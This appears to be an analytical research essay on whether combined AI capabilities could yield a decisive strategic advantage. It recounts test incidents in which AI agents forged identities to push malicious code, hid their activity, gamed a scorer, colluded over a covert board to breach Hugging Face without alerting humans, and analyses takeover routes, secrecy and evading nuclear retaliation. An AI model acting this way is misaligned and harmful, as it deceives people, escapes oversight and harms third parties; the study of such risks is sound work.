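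In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it, so the agent had to persuade a person as well as write working code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

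The agent thus tried to use manipulation to remove the bottleneck in a cyberattack, but this failed. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One member of the public opened some of the code, but had become suspicious and used an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm.

The refusal does not contradict the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI persuaded strangers better than expert humans did. Those participants were discussing policy with a partner they had no particular reason to distrust, whereas a maintainer expects bad proposals and can read the code. One refusal is also little evidence about the chance of success over many attempts, because an agent can move on to other projects. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on alert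 people rather than a technical barrier.

AISI counted 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 as out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, so these counts may overstate the difference between the models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them, though AISI had meant to test the agents separately.

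The set-up explains some of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, but it is still evidence of its ability to do so, since the maintainer received the same messages either way.

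AISI noticed the activity when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system, and it ended the activity within about an hour. The first unauthorised action had taken place three days earlier, but AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

Two weeks before AISI's incident, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report.

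The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

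Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found it could leave messages in a shared service that the agents got software from. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

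The board let each agent build on what others had found. On 10 July, one agent came across working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Agents then specialised in different parts of the attack, and a few coordinators assigned the work. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling one worker on Hugging Face's servers to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

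Coordination between agents has a separate effect from their number. If each of 700 agents had a 1 per cent chance of finding a useful password, the chance that at least one would find it is 99.9 per cent, even if they never communicated. Sharing the password on the board gave all the agents access, when otherwise only the finder could have used it.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. In the clearest example, the group learned part of the command that started the test's scoring program. That program started only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Some agents left behind scripts that would report to the board when the scoring program ran, and one of those reports included part of the command. The agents that did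 this gained nothing for themselves and risked failing their own tasks.

Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent hesitated to give up the rest of its run, but appears to have agreed. Social pressure contributed to hacking projects here, but the recruiter and the recruit were copies of the same or similar models with much the same goal, so people would be harder to persuade. METR saw few explicit trades and no attempts to free-ride on the others' work.

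The cooperation also caused problems. Agents ignored one another's requests to wait, accidentally set off false alarms, and spread confident predictions that proved wrong. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The chain stopped mainly because a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, ended at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not deliberately help end the attack, since it did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

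### A link the agents declined

At one point, the agents could have used their hacking to manipulate someone. They had taken over another organisation's rented computing environment, which gave them access to an email account. One agent considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be social engineering and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

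The restraint was narrow, since these agents were using a stolen environment and hundreds of them later attacked a company. A different agent had a choice of stolen Hugging Face credentials for requesting access to a dataset. It picked an account that looked well established because a request from it was more likely to succeed. This is a small example of cyberattack supporting manipulation. METR does not report whether the request worked.

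Comparing the veto with AISI's incident shows why ability alone is not enough to infer a link between capabilities. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a maintainer. The agents at OpenAI had a real email account and someone to write to, and could surely have written a polite request, but they stopped after one objection. A different agent reading the board at that moment might have approved.

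### What the agents wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test, and neither investigation found any that did so for money or to gain power over people. METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
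| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, which was the primary motive of about 60 per cent of the agents. About 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers online. The two accounts overlap because most agents wanted both. But many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which favours METR's reading for those who joined later. The search for Hugging Face credentials, however, began because the agent that had founded the board wanted a restricted dataset of another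 model's attempts at a similar test.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks at once. Instead, the information they had gathered about the test led them to spend days on damaging work.

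Many of the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts only rarely limited what agents did, and that none of them tried to alert a human. Their willingness to continue matters more for estimating danger than whether they were after the scorer or the answers. An AI with a modest goal and no hostile aims can still combine capabilities harmfully when its way to that goal is blocked. Some agents also came to treat helping the group as a reason in itself, and two-thirds showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal.

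METR's evidence about motives has a serious weakness. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule this out. The investigators also did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The figures for messages and participants are more reliable because they come from a copy of the board and from searches of the agents' records.

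The agents also ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the reduction may be less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent founded the board and the others only had to find it.

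### People directing an AI

Nobody had asked for the attacks at AISI and OpenAI, but in the 2025 espionage campaign people deliberately used an AI for hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and detected in mid-September 2025.

AI News reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People intervened at only four to six critical points in each campaign. According to eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, Claude mapped networks, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and wrote reports that other operators could use to continue the work. People reviewed its findings at the key points and approved data exfiltration.

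People set the goals and made the judgements, while the AI did most of the work. If people had previously done all of the work and now did only 10 to 20 per cent, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper estimate, because the percentage is a share of tactical operations, not of hours worked, and the decisions left to people may have been the hardest part.

Checking the AI's work would have taken up some of the time it saved. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials it lacked. The article also notes that some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's account. The company was describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders could not see the records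 behind the 80-90% figure.

Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because the attackers were using its model through its service. A group that ran a model on its own computers would not face this obstacle, but it would still have to direct the model or find an AI that could. At OpenAI ten months later, agents chose their own target and organised hundreds of other agents for several days without any human direction. They were good at dividing up the work but poor at deciding whether it was worth doing, and a human supervisor might have helped them most with that decision.

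### Biology and compounding loops

No AI in these cases designed anything biological or recruited anyone for laboratory work. The closest case was an ordinary training exercise at OpenAI in May 2026, in which agents needed a protein database file they could not reach. One left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it. This hints at how hacking might supply data for biological research, but the agents were only trying to finish an exercise, and a data file would not have given them laboratory skills.

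The evidence for loops is better, at least within cyberattacks. At Hugging Face, access to one system provided credentials for others, which provided more access. Later agents could also use what earlier ones had gained. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model at OpenAI found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the board. OpenAI had removed an earlier version of the board on 6 July, and agents had built a new one two days later.

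The attack seemed to compound on 11 July, when the share of agents on the board taking part in it rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of the first successful intrusion. More agents made more discoveries, which attracted more agents. This growth was limited because nearly all the agents on the board had already joined and they had no way to increase their own numbers. All of them came from batches that OpenAI had launched for the test, and activity on the board fell when many of those batches ended. The limit would no longer hold if agents could start new copies of themselves on machines they had taken over, but neither report describes them doing so.

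Training also created a slower feedback loop. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for exploiting their surroundings, which made later versions of the model more likely to do the same. The internal model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents were already using an improvised board. Over one of that model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Each success made the model more inclined to try again, which is different from making it more skilled. The loop also depended on OpenAI continuing to train the model, which it stopped doing on 25 July.

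The table lists the links that these cases provide evidence for, and some important links that they don't. "In the world" includes tests in which agents acted against real people or systems. "Not in these cases" means only that the four cases contain no example.

| Link | Where seen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets to coercion | Tests only | Models threatened a fictional person with information they had not had to steal (VentureBeat) |
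| Stolen identity to trust | In the world, result unknown | An agent requested data through a stolen account that looked established (METR) |
| Manipulation to cyberattack | In the world, unsuccessful | Fake identities pressed a software maintainer, who refused (AISI) |
| Coordination to cyberattack | In the world | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, until many of them ended and the company shut out the rest (METR) |
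| Human direction to cyberattack | In the world | People made a few key decisions and Claude did most of the work, until Anthropic intervened (AI News) |
| Cyberattack to further cyberattack | In the world | Agents reused credentials, accounts and keys that other agents had obtained or left behind (OpenAI, AISI) |
| Cyberattack to computing power | In the world, on a small scale | Agents used another organisation's rented environment as a base for the attack (OpenAI) |
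| Cyberattack to better AI | Not in these cases | Agents took private code and test data from an AI company but did not build a better model with them |
| Money to any other capability | Not in these cases | – |
| Any capability to biological design | Not in these cases | Agents looked for a protein file during an ordinary exercise (OpenAI) |
| A loop between different capabilities that compounds | Not in these cases | Participation in the Hugging Face attack grew quickly, but only among agents that OpenAI had launched |

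## Whether combined capabilities add up to a decisive advantage

No known incident contains a loop that compounds across different capabilities, so the case for a decisive advantage (one sufficient for world domination) still depends on argument. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI, or a group using one, becomes good enough at some capability to get past existing defences.
2. It can convert what it gains into whatever its other capabilities need.
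3. It converts these gains faster than defenders can respond.
4. Defenders don't notice the effort, or they notice it and cannot stop it.
5. The resulting advantage survives retaliation.

According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine expect a lead in AI research to widen until nobody can catch up, and they expect the leader to turn it into new weapons. But one can accept that there will be a leader and still doubt that it will stay ahead or turn its lead into such weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a possible American national AI project and lists keeping its lead and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges.

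### The objection from many steps

A story that depends on many premises is less probable than it sounds. If there are five premises, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 3 per cent.

Sotala answers this objection with disjunctive scenarios, in which any of several routes could lead to disaster. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the opposite kind of model conjunctive, because disaster requires several conditions together. Adding a condition to a conjunctive model can only lower the probability of disaster, while adding a route to a disjunctive model can only raise it. The EA Forum page points out that both are simplifications, because a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds on its own.

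The reply works well for the first two premises. An AI that fails at hacking may succeed at manipulation, and one that cannot steal money may earn it. Sotala also says in his earlier post that his four routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to become far more powerful.

But the routes may share a step. If every route has to survive nuclear retaliation, and the chance of that is 5 per cent, the chance of a decisive advantage cannot exceed 5 per cent, however many routes there are. The reply therefore works only if at least one route avoids retaliation. A gradual transfer of power might be one, since people would hand over control voluntarily and there would be no attack to retaliate against.

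### Defenders with the same AI

The test evidence for the first premise is strongest for hacking. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened network that AISI had built, but no human defenders were watching it. In a real attack, defenders would be watching and could use the same models.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how better AI would affect each. Defenders decide how to lay out their networks and can observe what happens on them, but they also have to keep their services running and get changes through more bureaucracy than attackers do. Attackers choose the target and the time, and need only one success. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

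Equal access to AI would therefore not guarantee a stalemate, and access may not be equal. A company that has just trained a new model may, for a while, be the only one with anything as capable. Even after defenders get the model, they have to find and fix their weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Large organisations can pay for skilled teams that work around the clock, but smaller ones cannot. Critical infrastructure in the United States covers sixteen sectors, with so many different systems that defending them all well is difficult.

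Defence may be harder still in biology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", or investing heavily in defensive technologies, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. A new vaccine has to be given to people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. The first premise is therefore plausible for more than one capability. However, getting past a defence does not always gain the attacker something useful. An epidemic, for example, harms people without giving the attacker control of anything.

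### Experiments, factories and energy

The second premise requires the AI to turn access, information or money into lasting power, and much of that power is physical. Pimpale reports the objection that a "wonderweapon" may need energy, physical experiments and other slow or costly resources as well as intelligence. Armed forces may also struggle to integrate the weapon with what they already have, and it may not work in the field.

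Suppose a weapon needs ten successive tests, each lasting three months. Testing takes two and a half years even if the AI needs no time to think between tests. A more intelligent AI might learn as much from four tests, which would take a year, or run several at once if none depended on the results of another. Intelligence can therefore save a lot of time by reducing the number of tests, but it cannot make a three-month test finish in a day. Factories and power stations also take time to build.

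Pimpale offers a partial reply. He expects an early superintelligence to start with technologies that people already foresee and that would probably arrive within 20 to 50 years even without it. H. G. Wells, for instance, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. An AI might therefore need little basic research, though someone would still have to test and manufacture any weapon.

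*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could also cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. Its evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including parts, assembly and launches.

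These accounts alone support a smaller saving. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent as much as they do now, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, direct costs would also have to drop by about 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect large savings there too. Direct costs include pay for engineers and inspectors, and some components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

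Making missile defence ten times cheaper would not by itself make it faster to build. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discusses a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, it would cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. But building it would take less than 20 years only if factories, launches and testing also sped up.

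The second premise is therefore strongest where an AI can use things that already exist. It could buy a company, persuade a government to lend it resources, or run on computers that others have built. Sotala notes that an AI's creators might willingly help it because they believed it was safe, and that they might have the resources of a large corporation or a state.

### Can defenders keep up?

For the third premise, Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage grows faster than these states adapt, even for a year or two, they are vulnerable during that time.

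Something like this happened in the Cold War. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never tracked them well enough to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

A future window could be wider. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that governments are generally very slow to change the systems they rely on for strategic defence. If AI greatly accelerated science and technology, governments might not be able to fix weaknesses as fast as a rival found them.

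But some countermeasures are simple. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles as ways to protect mobile missile launchers. A country can use these even if its AI is worse than its rival's, and each decoy gives the attacker one more target to check or destroy.

Pimpale thinks costs will eventually favour the country with better AI. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so missile defence costs too much to be practical. If interceptors cost $100,000, a country with worse AI could not restore its deterrent by building more missiles, because its rival could stop each one for a tenth of the price.

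However, the example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. With the tenfold saving that Pimpale predicts, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the weaker country could still add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI will improve more at recognising decoys or at designing them. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks AI could improve military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance.

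Other AI projects may also keep up with the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the view that rivals will always be only slightly behind and will form coalitions against the leader. This objection is strong unless a lead in AI research compounds, and the available estimates of how much AI research speeds up further AI research are too rough to show whether it would.

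### Secrecy, and people who might talk

The amount of secrecy the fourth premise requires depends on whether a capability is, in Pimpale's terms, public or covert. Only a covert capability loses its value if rivals discover it in time. A plan to dominate the world might need both kinds. The AI or group would gather strength in secret until it was strong enough to make open threats, and discovery would do the most damage to the plan shortly before that point.

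Some preparations are much easier to hide than others. Winter-Levy notes that other countries might not know if the United States began using AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects. But they would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built huge missile defences, and would have time to respond. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about its effect on the balance of power.

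An AI's effort to gain a decisive advantage may also succeed openly. Sotala suggests that allies might protect the AI from retaliation, or that it might control an organisation that nobody could attack without enormous damage to bystanders. If the AI's creators trusted it and gave it what it asked for, it would not need a secret operation, and only its intentions would be hidden.

A plan that does need secrecy becomes riskier with each person who knows about it. If each of n collaborators independently has a probability p of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does so is

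1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that 30 people each have a 2 per cent chance, an invented figure, of exposing a plan over its whole duration. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the 2 per cent were the risk per year and the plan took three years, the chance would be about 84 per cent.

An AI might reduce this risk by not telling its collaborators who they are working for. Someone who thinks they are delivering equipment for an ordinary company knows of no plan to reveal and has no reason to feel guilty. In the table, such a person is assumed to be a tenth as likely to expose the plan as someone who knows about it.

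| Collaborators | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 10 who know the plan, at 2% each | 18% |
| 30 who know the plan, at 2% each | 45% |
| 100 who know the plan, at 2% each | 87% |
| 30 who do not know it, at 0.2% each | 6% |
| 3 who know it and 27 who do not | 11% |
| 150 who do not know it, at 0.2% each | 26% |

The last row accounts for a drawback of secrecy. People who don't know the purpose of their work can't use their own judgement to further it, so the AI may have to divide the work into many small jobs and hire more people. These people also have no reason to keep their work secret. A driver might tell anyone about a strange delivery, and an investigator who heard several such fragments might work out the rest. Some jobs, such as opening a secure building for a stranger, are suspicious in themselves.

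The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If recruits know one another, they may be more likely to all stay silent or all confess. For the same average risk per person, this correlation makes it less likely that anyone confesses, but a single arrest could expose the whole group.

Exposure doesn't always stop a plan, because someone has to believe the informant and act in time. If that happened for only half of informants, the chance of failure with 30 knowing collaborators would fall from 45 to 26 per cent. The AI could also use copies of itself instead of people for work that doesn't require a body. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

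### Surviving retaliation

A nuclear-armed country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Attacking it first would be suicidal, even for a much stronger country. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power to coerce Russia on matters Russia cares about enough. An advantage would therefore be decisive only if it overturned nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such an advantage a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves deterrence intact.

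According to Pimpale, deterrence depends on three conditions. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, its weapons must still work, and the damage must matter to the attacker. An advantage overcomes deterrence only if it removes at least one of these conditions.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation: destroying all the victim's weapons, disabling the communications that control them, and intercepting the weapons the victim launches. Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to destroy. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate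 automatically if its leaders were killed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that other countries could adopt automated systems for the same reason, though critics think these would be highly dangerous.

The attacker also has to succeed against nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 300 weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.98 per cent per weapon. If the rate stayed at 99 per cent but a missile defence stopped nine out of ten survivors, there would be a 74 per cent chance that nothing got through. These figures assume that failures are independent, which may not be true, since a single breakthrough could reveal a whole fleet or a single trick could hide it. The attacker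 also could not test the full plan in advance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice as a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, V the value of success, D the damage if it fails and I the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, V must exceed 102 when π is 0.5, about 12 when π is 0.9, and about 2 when π is 0.99. Better intelligence about a rival's weapons could therefore make an attack tempting well before success was certain. The paper then assumes that the loser of a race to AGI would have no credible second strike. If that is true, the fifth premise follows, but the model provides no independent evidence for it.

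Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence could fail. An attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He argues that this is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. With cheaper engineering, a country might afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo. Each step is conceivable, but he gives little evidence that one country could complete them all before its rivals responded.

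How much retaliation a country would accept is partly a political question. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, but American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as important. A leader who would accept the loss of two cities needs a less thorough first strike than one who would accept none.

Nuclear deterrence is a strong objection to the idea that a state could gain a decisive advantage, but a less reliable one when applied to an AI acting for itself, without a country. Pimpale notes that threats against a population cannot deter a terrorist or dictator who is indifferent to it, and an AI might be just as indifferent to the loss of cities. But the AI would still need computers and electricity, so retaliation could matter to it if it could neither hide nor rebuild.

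Surviving retaliation would still not guarantee that other countries obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority against its opponents in Vietnam and against the Taliban, and lost both wars. AI might make occupation and surveillance easier, but an actor that could destroy every army might still be unable to govern the defeated countries.

### What a major advantage can do without

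A major strategic advantage requires only the ability to cause a catastrophe, so it doesn't need all five premises.

| Premise | For a decisive advantage | For a major advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past defences | Needed | Needed for at least one capability that can do enough damage |
| Converting gains | Needed to turn one success into general power | Not needed if one capability is enough |
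| Outrunning defenders | Needed until rivals can no longer recover | Needed only until the damage is done |
| Staying hidden or unstoppable | Needed until the holder can dominate openly | Needed only until the damage is done |
| Surviving retaliation | Needed | Not needed |

If each premise had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 3 per cent. The chance that the three a major advantage always needs held would be 12.5 per cent. The difference between these chances could be larger in reality, because a major advantage needs only weaker versions of the third and fourth premises. For example, a disease might spread beyond control before anyone knew who had released it, even if investigators found the culprit a month later.

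The first premise remains a serious obstacle, because taking over a network or designing a virus is still far from killing ten million people. The threat of retaliation can also deter an attacker that wants to survive, but not one that expects to be destroyed anyway or believes it can hide.

A major advantage may also help an AI gain a decisive one through extortion. Each concession would make the next threat stronger, unless the first threat led the victims to unite against the AI.

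Even a failed attempt to gain a decisive advantage could make nuclear war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the mere impression that a rival can find one's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Horowitz (2026) expects that states less confident in their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack will be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

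## When several AIs, companies or states have such capabilities

When several actors have dangerous capabilities, the links between those capabilities can help either the leader or its rivals. The leader benefits if it can keep the results to itself. For example, a company whose AI discovers a better training method can secretly use that method to build a better model. But rivals can use the method too if it is published, and a weaker project that is good at hacking can end the lead by stealing the leader's research. The leader can also use cyberattacks to advance its own AI research and lengthen its lead.

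### What a head start is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them t months ahead, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then 2^(t/d) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable, and a twelve-month lead makes it 8 times as capable. That is slightly faster than AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Since the same lead in months produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would favour whichever project entered it first, as long as the others could not copy its work.

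An eightfold lead in some measured ability can give a much larger or smaller advantage in power, depending on the job. Suppose the leader's AI can usually complete tasks that take a person up to 16 hours, while the follower's can usually complete only those that take up to 2 hours. Both can do a one-hour job, so the lead is worth little there. On a ten-hour job, the leader's AI usually succeeds and the follower's usually fails, which may matter far more than a factor of 8 suggests. If the job also needs a factory that neither project has, neither can complete it.

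Kokotajlo compares military strength on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Nobody knows how many points an eightfold lead in AI would add to a country's rating. An extra 100 points would raise an evenly matched country's chance of winning a war from 50 to 64 per cent, and an extra 400 would raise it to 91 per cent.

### Can a gradual takeoff still produce one winner?

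Kokotajlo's 2019 post considers a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 per cent or more. He starts from the belief that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

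A project can get ahead of equally inventive rivals by keeping its own discoveries secret while using the ones they publish. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and nine publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, the tenth project can use 100 discoveries and each of the others only 90.

Kokotajlo thought a company could keep such secrets for long enough. Research might speed up enormously, but leaking and spying would still be done by humans in much the same institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he argued that a whole economy is much leakier than an AI project. AI companies can also survive for years without a profit, so they don't need to sell their discoveries at once. He also thought a coalition against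 the leader would find it harder to pool research than trade, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader is 100 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. Once everyone works ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

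He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays the same number of seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration, so the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

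The correction greatly changes the value of a lead. Suppose the doubling time falls from twelve months to four. If the leader stays six months ahead, its advantage rises from a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. If its lead shrinks proportionally, to two months, the advantage stays at 1.4.

The review does not rule out a single winner. Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that leads of this length are common. He also thinks that one company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. When a reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". These judgements are not based on data, and the historical comparison rests on a 30-year lead that nobody has ever had.

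### Theft, hardware and borrowed power

Theft may now be more effective than it was in the 1940s. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that a state could spy on most AI companies with just one unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program. After Soviet spies stole knowledge, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to use it. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the finished product. A rival that does this every six months stays within about six months of the leader, however fast the leader moves. The rival still needs chips to run the model, though, and may lack the people to build the next one.

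A commenter on Kokotajlo's review countered that if research speeds up and spying does not, the leader can accumulate more secrets before anyone steals them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. AI that is good at hacking could speed up spying too, which makes the commenter's premise doubtful.

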